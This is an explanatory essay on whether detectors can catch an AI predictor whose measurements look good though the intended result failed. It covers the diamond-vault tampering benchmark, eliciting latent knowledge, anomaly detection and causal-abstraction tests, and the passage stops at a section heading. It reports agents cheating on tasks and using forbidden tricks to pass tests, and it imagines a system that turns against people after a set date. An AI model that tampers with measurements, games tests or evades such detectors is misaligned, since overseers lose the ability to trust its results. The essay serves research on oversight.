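# Whether a predictor computes one shared fact behind several measurements, and when that assumption fails

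## Predictors, measurements and the assumption of a shared fact

People who train AI systems often cannot observe the result they want, so they train on measurements of it. For example, they may train on whether a program passes its tests instead of whether it is correct. Measurement tampering occurs when a system makes several measurements look good although the result did not occur. One type of proposed defence tries to detect tampering from the internal state of a model that predicts the measurements. If the model first computes whether the result occurred and then derives each measurement from the answer, its internal state must contain that answer, and a detector might be able to read it. Researchers disagree about whether trained models work this way, and about whether the question has a definite meaning.

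In late 2026, AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% of runs with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by using a forbidden trick. The trick was used by 7% of agents working alone and 33% in the first round of teamwork, when the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

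### A diamond in a vault

The usual example is a toy dataset of short Python programs from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Each program begins with a list, the vault, that holds one Diamond object. A protector, which plays the part of the AI, runs a few lines of code that may change the vault, and then a robber does the same. The last three lines print the measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the vault's contents as text. If the diamond is left alone, the program prints a shine of 5, a hardness of 5 and text that includes "Diamond". If the robber simply removes the diamond, none of the three measurements match these values.

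In one of the less simple programs, the protector replaces the function that reports shine with one that always returns 5, and the function that prints the contents with one that always prints a diamond. The protector also puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves the rock, and all three readings are still good.

In this setting, a predictor is a language model that receives the program as text and predicts the three measurements without running it. The latent fact is what the measurements are meant to reveal, here whether a Diamond object is still in the list after both parties have acted. Roger and colleagues call an input a real positive if its measurements are all good and the diamond is there, and a fake positive if its measurements are all good but the diamond is gone, as in the example with the rock. A good predictor correctly predicts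 three good measurements in both cases. Its users would like to know, ideally before anyone carries out the plan, whether it is predicting a safe diamond or only good measurements.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 "easy" templates for actions, which never produce a good reading once the diamond has gone, and 76 "hard" ones. The trusted distribution uses only the easy templates and represents situations simple enough that people can be sure the measurements match the truth. The untrusted distribution mixes easy and hard templates and represents everything people cannot check. Of its 20,000 training programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three bad readings, and 15% have readings that disagree. The researchers generated the programs, so they know the truth about all of them, but they withhold it from the detectors and use it for scoring and for a best-case comparison.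 The split resembles a realistic situation in which people can follow what an AI does when it has only learned to imitate them, but may not be able to after it is trained further for high reward.

Most of the detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and return a score for some property. Roger and colleagues judge a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn real positive gets a higher score than a randomly drawn fake one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compare only inputs whose measurements all look good, since a bad reading already gives a warning. A probe that tracks only whether all the measurements look good therefore does no better than guessing, even if it tracks this perfectly.

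### What trusted labels leave open

Suppose someone has an accurate predictor and wants a probe for the latent fact. The obvious plan is to train the probe on trusted inputs, where people know the truth. Write y for the fact (1 if the diamond is there, 0 if not) and m₁, m₂, m₃ for the measurements. On every trusted input,

y = m₁ = m₂ = m₃.

So the labels "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements look good" are identical on the trusted data. A probe that detects the diamond and a probe that detects good-looking measurements give the same answers on this data and have the same training loss, and more trusted data won't distinguish them. They differ on fake positives, where the measurements look good but the diamond is missing, and nobody has labels for those cases.

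Untrusted inputs do come with measurements, but a probe trained on those measurements learns to predict them rather than the underlying fact. Roger and colleagues trained their predictors to output "all measurements good" alongside the separate readings, so the activations certainly contain that property in a form a probe can read, and a probe can easily learn it instead of the fact. The activations may or may not contain the fact in such a form. According to Roger and colleagues, training a model on trusted labels alone can still succeed if the untrusted inputs are not too different and the fact is easier to compute than the appearance of it, but neither condition is guaranteed.

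The problem predates the benchmark. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond and a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show. They asked how to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions about what is really going on, and described two reporters that training might produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe on seeing the predicted video. If people label only the scenes they understand, and make no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly. *ELK prize results*, a later page from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the 2021 report, explains that both answer "yes" when the diamond is on the pedestal, but only the direct translator answers "no" when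 the camera falsely shows it there. A human simulator differs slightly from a probe for "all measurements good", because it reproduces a person's judgement rather than a conjunction of three readings, but the problem has the same form.

Roger and colleagues deliberately left hand-made, labelled examples of tampering out of the trusted set. The true label would have to come from some further measurement, such as a person's judgement of the data, and they wanted methods that still work when tampering can fool that measurement too. People may also be unable to build convincing, sophisticated fakes and still be sure of the truth. Christiano and colleagues considered a version of this approach in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool an onlooker. This defeats a reporter that copies the naive onlooker, but not one that reasons as well as possible within human concepts. Such a reporter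 would pass every test a human operator could set and still miss tampering that exploits a physical effect no human understands.

### Same outputs, different workings

The predictor's inner workings might identify the fact even if labels cannot. In the earlier example of the program with the rock, two predictors could both give the right answer.

One predictor works out that the diamond is gone and uses that fact to predict each measurement. The shine should drop, but the protector has replaced the shine function, so the reading will be 5. The hardness should drop too, but the rock prevents that. The printed text should lose the word "Diamond", but the printing function is also fake. In an untampered program there are no such exceptions, so whether the diamond is present determines all three predictions. The predictor computes z = g(x) from the program x, and then predicts each measurement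 as hᵢ(z, tᵢ(x)), where tᵢ(x) stands for any clues about tampering with measurement i.

The other predictor uses a separate computation, kᵢ(x), for each measurement and never computes whether the diamond is there. To predict shine, it checks whether anyone has replaced the function. If so, it takes the value the new function returns; if not, it finds the shiniest object in the list. It then predicts hardness and the printed text the same way.

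If hᵢ(g(x), tᵢ(x)) = kᵢ(x) for every program x, the two predictors agree on every input, tampered or not, so comparing inputs with outputs can't tell them apart. A predictor could also combine the two approaches, deriving shine and hardness from one common state and predicting the printed text separately.

A predictor could plausibly compute each measurement separately. In another dataset by Roger and colleagues, the shared fact is whether a function is correct, and the measurements are the results of its test cases. They point out that a predictor could predict these results without ever assessing whether the function is correct. For each test, it would only need to look for errors or omissions in the lines of code which that test runs.

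### Three claims in one sentence

To say that a predictor "knows" whether the diamond is in the vault is to run together three claims, which need different evidence:

1. The fact can be read from the predictor's activations.
2. The prediction of every measurement uses it.
3. The internal state that stands for the fact on trusted inputs also stands for it on untrusted ones.

A probe trained with true labels tests only whether a fact can be read from a predictor's internal state. For example, the predictor that handles each measurement separately must keep a record of what the vault contains to find the hardest object, and after the robbery the vault contains only a rock. Someone with true labels could train a probe to read "no diamond" from this record, and the probe would score well even though no step of the computation depends on whether a diamond is present. The three predictions may even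 use the same record of the vault's contents. They would then share a list of objects from which the fact follows, but it is not obvious whether that counts as sharing the fact.

Roger and colleagues distinguished two requirements for a good dataset, readability and use. For readability, models trained on the true labels should be able to recover the fact, and the researchers measured whether they could. For use, the predicted measurements should depend on a prior computation of the fact. The researchers tried to build datasets where this seems likely, but conceded that "there is no simple test that can confirm that this structure is present". Evidence of use has to come from intervention, in which an experimenter overwrites the state that seems to represent the diamond and observes whether all three predictions change accordingly.

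Even a clean result of that kind on trusted programs would not show how the predictor handles untrusted ones. It might derive everything from a single diamond state when the code only adds and removes objects, but go through the functions one by one when the code starts to replace them. Outside a laboratory, nobody could check this against the truth, because the truth is by definition unavailable for untrusted inputs.

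A detector that relies on the shared fact needs all three claims to be true. Readability alone means that there is something to find, but doesn't show where to look. If every prediction uses the fact, a search can look for what the predictions have in common. The result is useful only if its meaning stays the same on the inputs where tampering can occur.

### How a simplified picture became an assumption

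In the 2021 report, the shared fact was little more than part of a simplified picture of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues depicted one stage that figures out what is going on and a later stage that extracts the video, and they attached the reporter to the first stage's result. They added in a footnote, "The model need not actually be divided into parts like this." Their argument did not require this division, because they wanted training methods that succeed however the predictor works, and a simplified picture was enough to construct cases in which a method fails.

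The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, puts more weight on the predictor's inner structure. It proposes using inputs free of tampering to find the normal reason why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera, then checking whether the same reason applies to each new input. Different predictors will have different reasons. A simple predictor may treat diamonds as basic objects that stay put, while another may simulate atoms and reflected light, so that the diamond's persistence follows only indirectly.

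If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training inputs, a clever defence that stops a thief is as new as a forged video, so a detector with a single sensor may flag both. Adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, could solve this problem. Whether no thief comes or a defence stops one, the camera image and the plate reading are both good because the diamond is safe. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the tampering produces the good readings instead. "The diamond is safe" can therefore be located as the earliest point where the causal histories of the two sensors meet, provided that the predictor contains such a point.

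Roger and colleagues made that proviso explicit in an appendix, using an imaginary robot named Rob. Rob understands step by step how the predictor works on trusted inputs and knows nothing else. He receives the full record of how the predictor arrived at the first measurement on a new input with all-good readings, and has to deduce what it will predict for the others. On a real positive, he reaches the step that he knows computes whether there is a diamond. The value is "yes", so he expects the other readings to be good too. On a fake positive, the good reading comes about in a way he has never seen, so he can deduce nothing about the others, and this failure serves as the alarm.

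For this to work, the predictor has to compute something like "is the diamond still in the vault" and then predict each measurement from it. Roger and colleagues thought this idea might not be coherent without further assumptions about how the predictor represents the fact, since Rob needs some criterion for which step computes whether the diamond is there. They also thought the predictor might use entirely different structure on untrusted inputs, with no shared computation of the fact. Rob would then find the real positives as strange as the fake ones, and would raise the alarm even when the diamond was safe.

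## The case that an accurate predictor computes the fact once

Suppose a robber plans to feed an old recording into the vault's camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts a video of an undisturbed diamond. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues argued that this predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because if nothing inside it reflected the tampering, it could not have forecast what the camera would show once the video no longer matched the room. Their test case was a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows mark which ones depend on which. If this predictor expects a diamond on screen because of tampering, the probabilities it assigns to those variables must somewhere reflect the tampering.

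That implies the predictor contains the information, but not that all the measurements depend on it in one shared place. Two considerations might support this further claim. A shared computation takes fewer resources, and the measurements agree too closely to have nothing in common.

### Cost and agreement

In the vault dataset, the protector takes between one and four actions and the robber between three and five. To predict any of the three readings (shine, hardness and text), a predictor may therefore have to follow as many as nine actions. It could follow them once and derive all three readings from the result, or follow them separately for each reading. A network has limited capacity, so training should favour following them once, and more strongly as the number of measurements grows. Roger and colleagues chose their tasks with a similar idea in mind, that a model predicting a program's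 output will probably have to track the values of important variables along the way. They write that such measurements "can be predicted well only if the predictor has a solid grasp" of the fact, though elsewhere they call this a hope.

A predictor saves the most computation by sharing the results that take the most work to compute. In the vault, that result is the list of objects left after the robbery. Checking the list for a diamond takes little extra computation, and a predictor could skip it. So the savings are a reason to expect shared work, but little reason to think that the shared result is the fact people care about.

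Agreement among the readings is a better guide to the fact itself. Half the trusted programs have three good readings and half have three bad ones. If the readings were independent, all three would match in only a quarter of the programs, but they match in every one. Cameras produce a much more specific pattern. As the Alignment Research Center points out, an image of a diamond consists of millions of pixels, views from different angles fit together, and the object keeps its position and features over time. These patterns suggest a diamond "out there in the world".

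An accurate predictor's forecasts have the same regularities. One explanation is that training made the predictor match reality, where the sensors agree. But only the weights remain after training, so the weights and inputs alone should also explain why the forecasts agree. The simplest candidate is that something inside the predictor represents the diamond and affects all the forecasts, as the real diamond affects all the sensor readings.

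A thief who wants the readings to look normal must make them agree some other way. The Alignment Research Center describes a heist in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom perfect replica would not restore the normal reason, since the theft violently disturbed the atoms in the vault and only careful engineering put an identical arrangement back. On this view, it may be impossible to steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason, and an action that managed it could count as not stealing. That last step makes the claim true partly by definition, and much then depends on finding the normal reason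 inside a given predictor.

### Rob the Robot

Roger and colleagues turn the idea into a test with Rob, their imaginary robot who understands the predictor only on trusted programs. Rob answers only formally precise questions, so even if he has some internal notion of whether the diamond is safe, nobody can ask him about it without first defining the diamond in terms of inputs, measurements and the relationships between them. Instead, he has to deduce the other forecasts from the computation behind the first.

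Take a program in which the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the vault, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond. Suppose the predictor does share one computation of the fact. The test then goes like this:

1. Rob reads the steps that lead to the forecast of a shine of 5.
2. Among them he recognises one from the trusted programs, where its value determined all three forecasts. Its value here is "yes".
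3. From the way the predictor uses this step, he deduces a hardness of 5 and a text that includes "Diamond".
4. The predictor does forecast both, so there is no alarm.

In the program with the rock, the predictor again forecasts a shine of 5, but it now gets this value from the protector's replacement function, which returns 5 whatever the vault holds. Rob has never seen a replaced function. The familiar step may well be present too, but with the value "no", which would lead him to expect bad readings. He has read nothing that bears on the rock or the fake printing function, so he cannot deduce that the hardness and the text will look good. The predictor forecasts that they will, and Rob's failure to deduce this serves as the alarm.

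It matters that Rob may infer only what follows from the steps in front of him. In the trusted data, a good shine reading always comes with two other good readings, so a robot that relied on statistics would expect good readings for the program with the rock as well. Its prediction would be correct, but it would be useless as a detector.

The test also depends heavily on step 2. If the predictor works out each measurement separately, the computation behind the first forecast may end with "the shiniest object has a shine of 5", and hardness doesn't follow from that. Rob would then raise the alarm on a safe diamond.

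### Explanations that are open to revision

Rob stands in for a procedure that a computer could carry out, and for the principles of such a procedure Roger and colleagues refer to work on a new kind of explanation. A proof would be too much to ask for, since nobody expects to prove that the weights of a complex predictor give rise to stable diamonds. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, described a weaker standard, the heuristic argument. It proceeds by deduction, as a proof does, but fills the gaps with a default guess. Someone who can estimate the probabilities of A and B, and knows nothing about any relation between them, presumes that they are independent:

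P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The estimate changes if someone later finds a relation between the quantities. The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Treating x and x + 2 as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, and so about N/(ln N)² pairs. Known corrections raise this by about 30%. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. The same reasoning about x and x + 1 also gives N/(ln N)² pairs, which is far too many, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

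A heuristic argument has to explain why a predictor's forecasts agree, starting from the presumption that they would not, whereas running the predictor many times and counting agreements only shows that they do. If two forecasts agree more often than expected by chance, the explanation must refer to something in the computation that connects them.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, one of the paper's authors, described a system's "mechanism" more loosely, as something close to a heuristic argument that makes it obvious why the system behaves as it does in training. A system that learned to add two numbers, and now adds larger ones with the same algorithm, still uses the same mechanism. Suppose instead that training ends on day 40, and that a system checks the date every day and turns against people from day 50. Any argument for its good behaviour in training must include the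 premise that it is always before day 50. That premise is false on day 50, so the explanation no longer applies, and a detector could notice this without knowing what the system is about to do.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to the Game of Life, an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

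In this example, scientists who don't know these rules observe the grid only through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. A glider takes four steps to move one cell diagonally, so it reaches B 100 steps after A. If the two sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists find this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They train a model to generate sensor readings, and it reproduces the excess. The model fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the sensors would report.

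The crudest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every step. A cell is then alive with a probability of 10% at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, and the estimate soon collapses towards zero. These figures are poor after the first step, because live cells cluster and stable clusters persist. More importantly, A and B remain independent throughout the calculation, so it leaves the entire excess unexplained. A better argument adds a specific series of events:

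1. With a probability of about 0.004% per cell, the starting grid happens to contain a glider. (Five given cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider takes four shapes in turn as it moves, which would account for the figure.)
2. The cells in the glider's way are probably empty, according to the crude estimate.
3. If the glider is on the diagonal through the sensors, the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

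The predicted rate of A-B patterns is now about 0.004%, forty times the rate under independence. This is still less than half the observed rate, partly because the argument leaves out gliders that form later. But the argument explains the correlation by a definite thing in the model, the glider. We can check whether a new A-B pattern came from a glider by looking at whether one appeared in that run and had a clear path.

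A fuller explanation would also include rival reasons. The Alignment Research Center lists coincidence, at a rate of 0.0001%, and an "acorn" (a small pattern that expands and might set off both sensors), at an illustrative 0.000001%. To exclude these, the scientists can require an explanation to account for at least 99.9% of the effect in the training data, and accept a new case as a glider only if every such explanation covers it. This works if the effect is the correlation between the sensors. Coincidence contributes nothing to the correlation, and gliders alone account for more than 99.9% of it, so an explanation can leave out both coincidences and acorns, and the scientists can flag both. The test fails to exclude coincidences if the effect is the A-B patterns themselves, because gliders produce only about 97.5% of those on these figures. An explanation would have to include coincidence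 to reach 99.9%, so coincidences would be accepted as gliders.

As evidence about what trained predictors do, the example has an obvious weakness: the grid is inside the model because the example puts it there. A much cheaper model could reproduce the same statistic without one. Whenever A fires, let B fire 100 steps later with a probability of 10%, which is 0.01% divided by 0.1%. This model contains no glider and no common cause, only a rule that leads from one sensor to the other. When the data are this thin, then, economy counts against a shared cause. It counts in favour only if the predictor has to cope with so many different situations that short rules fail, as a vault predictor might when every input is a new plan of action. (Theorems about "natural latents", hidden variables that different observations reveal equally well, address when the observations themselves pin down a common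 cause.)

### The latest common cause

A glider gun is a pattern that sends out gliders one after another. Suppose one forms by chance and fires along the diagonal. Every A-B pattern it causes comes from a real glider, but the test would flag them all. This is because the explanation from the training data includes the claim that gliders arise at random in the starting grid, and the gun's gliders did not. The scientists wanted to detect gliders, but their test detects anomalies instead. Labelled examples of guns would solve the problem, but the scientists may have no way to get them. Guns might exist only in worlds with complex AI systems that could also tamper with the sensors and fool whoever does the labelling.

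The proposed refinement is to define the glider by its place in the chain of causes. The gun, or the random starting cells, come before the glider, and the sensor readings come after it. The glider is the latest common cause of the readings: the last thing on which both of them depend or, traced backwards from the sensors, the first point where their histories meet. To find it, the test demands more of an explanation, which must now account for

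- the correlation between A and B in the training data,
- the firing of A on the new run, and
- the firing of B on the new run.

A pattern is suspect if some explanation does all this and still fails to account for the correlation on the new run.

With a glider gun, the hope is that any explanation of both the training correlation and B's firing on the new run also explains the A-B pattern. To explain the correlation, it must include the step "a glider that passes A and meets no debris will reach B". To explain B's firing on the new run, it must establish that a glider did pass A and meet no debris. Together, these yield the A-B pattern, wherever the glider came from. If one glider hits A and an unrelated one hits B, an explanation can account for each firing separately, so the pattern is rightly suspect.

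The vault with its camera and pressure plate has the same structure. In the Alignment Research Center's causal graph, the absence of a thief and a successful defence each lead to "the diamond is safe", which leads to both sensor readings. Tampering leads to the readings without passing through that node.

Write D for "the diamond is safe", T for tampering, C for a good camera image and P for a good plate reading, each equal to 1 or 0. On inputs without tampering, C = P = D, and therefore

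Cov(C, P) = Var(D).

Variance measures how much a quantity varies, and covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If the diamond is safe in half the cases, Var(D) and Cov(C, P) both equal 1/4. The two readings vary together because both follow D, so an explanation that accounts for nearly all of their covariance in the training data has to include the link from Var(D) to Cov(C, P). It can leave out the link from Var(T) to Cov(C, P) if tampering is absent from the training data or very rare.

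Suppose that a defence stops a thief on a new input. An explanation must account for both C and P, and it can only do so through D because nobody tampered. It must therefore include the link from the defence to D, even if no training input contained a thief. The links it already needed for the training data then also explain the agreement between C and P. If the input involves tampering instead, the explanation can include the links from T to C and from T to P but omit the one from Var(T) to Cov(C, P). It then accounts for each good reading but not for their agreement.

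| Why both readings look good | Explanation need only cover the agreement in training | Explanation must also cover each reading on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | No alarm | No alarm |
| A defence stops the thief | Possible false alarm | No alarm |
| A robber tampers with both sensors | Alarm | Alarm |

The search for a normal cause may pick out something slightly different from what a person would have named. The Alignment Research Center tries a similar approach on strawberries, looking for whatever normally makes a red colour, a green stem, seeds and a certain flavour occur together. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field would count if the refinement works, but an atom-for-atom replica would not, because a copying machine made its properties occur together. The post's author first thought this was a bug and later decided it was exactly right. I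 think that is probably true for someone who wants to keep a particular diamond. Someone who would be happy with any diamond of the same quality has a different fact in mind, and would need different measurements or training data to specify it.

### The correlation on a single input

None of this is a working method yet. In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a program for weighing heuristic arguments should have. For example, irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. They knew of no program with all six. Even with a satisfactory definition of an explanation, someone would have to find the explanations for a large model's behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible.

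The test would also flag every new input if an explanation could be split in any way. A new input always has some property that was rare in training, so the explanation could be split into one part for inputs with that property and another for inputs without it. The second part would cover nearly all the training data but would not apply to the new input. The Alignment Research Center hopes to rule this out by restricting how an explanation may be split, perhaps by allowing only parts of one given explanation that never mentions the property.

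The latest-common-cause proposal is hard to apply to a single input, and the Alignment Research Center had "mostly put it on the backburner" until its researchers understood explanations better. Covariance is a property of many inputs. On one new input, the camera image and the plate reading are both good, and neither varies. Yet the test depends on whether an explanation accounts for the correlation on that input, and the Center concedes that it is unclear what this means. Its researchers think they can make sense of it for cumulant propagation, a method that estimates averages, variances and covariances at each step of a computation from those at the step before, but they don't know how far beyond that it extends. Until someone settles this, "the diamond is the latest common cause of these two readings" has a fairly clear meaning for a whole dataset, but not for the single plan that somebody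 has to approve or reject.

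## The case that "computes the fact first" is undefined without further assumptions

Rob, the imaginary robot, has to recognise the step at which the predictor computes whether the diamond is in the vault. But a trained network has no labelled steps, only long lists of activations. This is why Roger and colleagues suspected that the idea of such a step might be incoherent without assumptions about how the predictor represents the fact. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, lets us state their suspicion mathematically. The phrase "computes the fact first" does need further assumptions, and each of the usual candidates is known to fail in some cases.

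### How to test for a step inside a network

The test starts from a hypothesized algorithm, drawn as a graph. In the vault example, the program leads to a node D, "the diamond is there", and D leads to the three forecasts, together with any clues about tampering.

An alignment map φ then connects the algorithm to the network. It converts the activations h of one layer into an equally long list of new variables, φ(h), and the researcher assigns some of these to D. The map must be invertible so that the researcher can edit the new variables and convert the result back into activations.

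The test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the diamond stays put in the base program and the robber takes it in the source program, with no tampering in either.

1. Run the network on both programs and record the activations.
2. Apply φ to both sets. In the base's list, overwrite the variables for D with their values from the source.
3. Turn the edited list back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its run on the base program.
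4. Compare its forecasts with what the algorithm gives when D takes its source value and everything else stays the same. Here, the algorithm gives three bad readings.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose defining "the network implements the algorithm" to mean that some permitted map makes the two agree under every corresponding intervention. They deliberately leave open which maps to permit.

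Even a perfect score on trusted programs would not show that the shared variable represents the diamond, because a node for "all three readings look good" would score just as well. The test can show at most that the forecasts share some variable.

### One AND or two?

Two small networks each receive two bits, a and b, and output a AND b twice, as y₁ and y₂, like two measurements of one fact. The shared network computes s = a AND b once and copies it to both outputs. The two-copy network computes a AND b separately in two places, as s₁ and s₂, and sends one to each output. The networks give the same outputs on all four inputs, even though they compute them differently.

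Let the base input be a = 1, b = 1 and the source input a = 0, b = 1.

| Value taken from the source | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s, in the shared network | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ only, in the two-copy network | 0 | 1 |
| s₁ and s₂ together, in the two-copy network | 0 | 0 |

If the hypothesis is that one node feeds both outputs, the shared network passes, and the two-copy network fails if the node must be a single unit. But a node can also be a group of units. If we treat the pair (s₁, s₂) as one joint variable, with (0,0) meaning 0 and (1,1) meaning 1, the two-copy network passes for every base and source. Whether it passes therefore depends on how we group its units into variables.

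Setting the pair to (0,1) would make the outputs differ, which can't happen in an algorithm with a single node. But no input puts the network in that state, and the definition Geiger and colleagues use allows a map to leave such states without a meaning. In practice, researchers usually test only values that some input produces. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the joint variable fails because every state of the pair must count as either 0 or 1. So whether the network computes AND once or twice can depend on whether we count edits that put the pair in a state no input produces.

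We can also make the two copies look like a single variable by recoding them. Let u = s₂ and d = s₁ XOR s₂, so that d is 1 if the copies differ. This loses no information, because s₁ = d XOR u. The outputs are now y₁ = d XOR u and y₂ = u. Since d is 0 on every input, replacing u and leaving d unchanged changes both outputs, just as replacing s does in the shared network.

Zaghw and colleagues show that after the same XOR recoding, an intervention may no longer set a variable to a fixed value. Before the recoding, an experimenter can set s₁ to 0 and leave s₂ alone. In the new variables, the same operation copies the current value of u into d. Zaghw and colleagues also prove a result that assumes someone has already divided the variables into blocks and assigned each block to a concept. A recoding preserves every abstraction built on those blocks if it only changes how each block encodes its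 values and perhaps reorders the variables. Any other recoding breaks at least one such abstraction. The result doesn't settle how to divide the variables into blocks, which is in dispute for the two-copy network.

The recoding can be a rotation, one of the mildest maps in use. If s₁ and s₂ are ordinary activations in the same layer, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives one variable proportional to s₁ + s₂ and another proportional to s₁ − s₂. The difference is always zero, and replacing the sum changes both copies at once.

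In this example, the opposite mistake can't happen: no map can make the shared network look as if it computed AND twice, because both outputs copy s and so agree whatever its value. This argument doesn't rule out the mistake for a vault predictor, because the readings disagree in some untrusted programs and an accurate predictor must be able to forecast that disagreement.

### Any network, any algorithm

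Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this freedom extends. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Distinct inputs keep distinct activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to give each node of the algorithm its own variable in the right order, with at least one variable to spare in each layer.
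- The network already gives the right output for every input.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that computes the right outputs has an alignment map for which every interchange intervention on the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

The conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual type of language model) with random weights almost surely keeps distinct inputs distinct. The condition on outputs can fail in principle, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in language models.

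The proof works by hiding the answers in the map. For a single layer and a single node D, it goes roughly like this:

1. Because distinct inputs have distinct activations, the activations identify the input. The map can therefore write a code number for the input into every one of the new variables. There are enough real numbers to give each input its own code. The variable for D now determines the value of D, along with everything else about the input.
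2. An interchange intervention puts the source's code into D's variable and leaves the base's code in the spare one. This mixed list never arises when the network runs normally, so we are still free to choose what φ⁻¹ does with it.
3. The mixed list identifies both inputs, and so determines what the algorithm would output. We let φ⁻¹ turn the list into activations from which the network produces that output. The condition on outputs guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to give each mixed list its own, so the map stays invertible.

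The intervention then succeeds because the map is a lookup table of the right answers. The same construction works whether the algorithm has one node for the diamond or a separate node for each measurement, so with unrestricted maps, a predictor that meets the conditions passes both the test for a shared fact and the test for separate computations.

As Geiger and colleagues put it, without limits on the map "every neural network implements every algorithm". They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that, on a loose enough definition, claims about which computation a physical system performs become trivial. Many philosophers replied that a proper mapping must also preserve cause-and-effect relations. The theorem strengthens the objection because its maps do preserve the effects of interventions.

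### What trained maps achieve

A proof that a map exists does not mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. The simplest only select neurons and leave the activations unchanged. Linear maps rotate or reflect the space of activations. The non-linear maps are small neural networks that can be run backwards.

One task was indirect object identification. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner node, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated as the giver. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network can already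 do the task, so it does not cover these models, and much of the ability must have come from the map.

In a second task, hierarchical equality, a small network receives four vectors and must determine whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. In a trained network, linear maps fitted this algorithm well in the first layer and much less well in the third, which might suggest where the network computes the equalities. With non-linear maps, the difference between the layers disappeared. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

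The maps did not work for another algorithm for this task, which copies the first vector into a node and does all the remaining work at the end. Every type of map scored about 50% on new examples, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those same examples, so it could memorise that many but learned nothing more general.

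Training seems to bring the language model closer to the algorithm, in that a simpler map is enough to reveal it. The largest Pythia model begins to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start of training, whereas maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for linear maps, but wrote that they could not justify the intuition formally.

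Another of their experiments comes much closer to the question of a shared fact. The network has to compute

(A AND B) OR (B AND C),

where A, B and C each state whether two vectors are equal. This is logically the same as B AND (A OR C). A network can therefore work out B once and combine it with A OR C, or it can use B inside two separate terms. The researchers trained one network to follow each method, so they knew the right answer, and then tested both networks for both algorithms. These are the approximate accuracies from the second layer on:

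| How the network was trained | Linear map, "B once" | Linear map, "B in two terms" | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use B once | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| To use B in two terms | 75% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

Linear maps clearly distinguish the two networks, while non-linear maps barely do. This is good evidence that a restricted test can detect sharing, though the conditions were favourable. Training had put each intermediate result in its own group of neurons, so even a map that only selects neurons found the right structure. The two terms are also not copies of B, and no rotation of them could recover B, because both are false whenever A and C are both false, whatever B is. A predictor that computes the same fact twice, like the two-copy network, would be harder to detect.

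### Several explanations for one network

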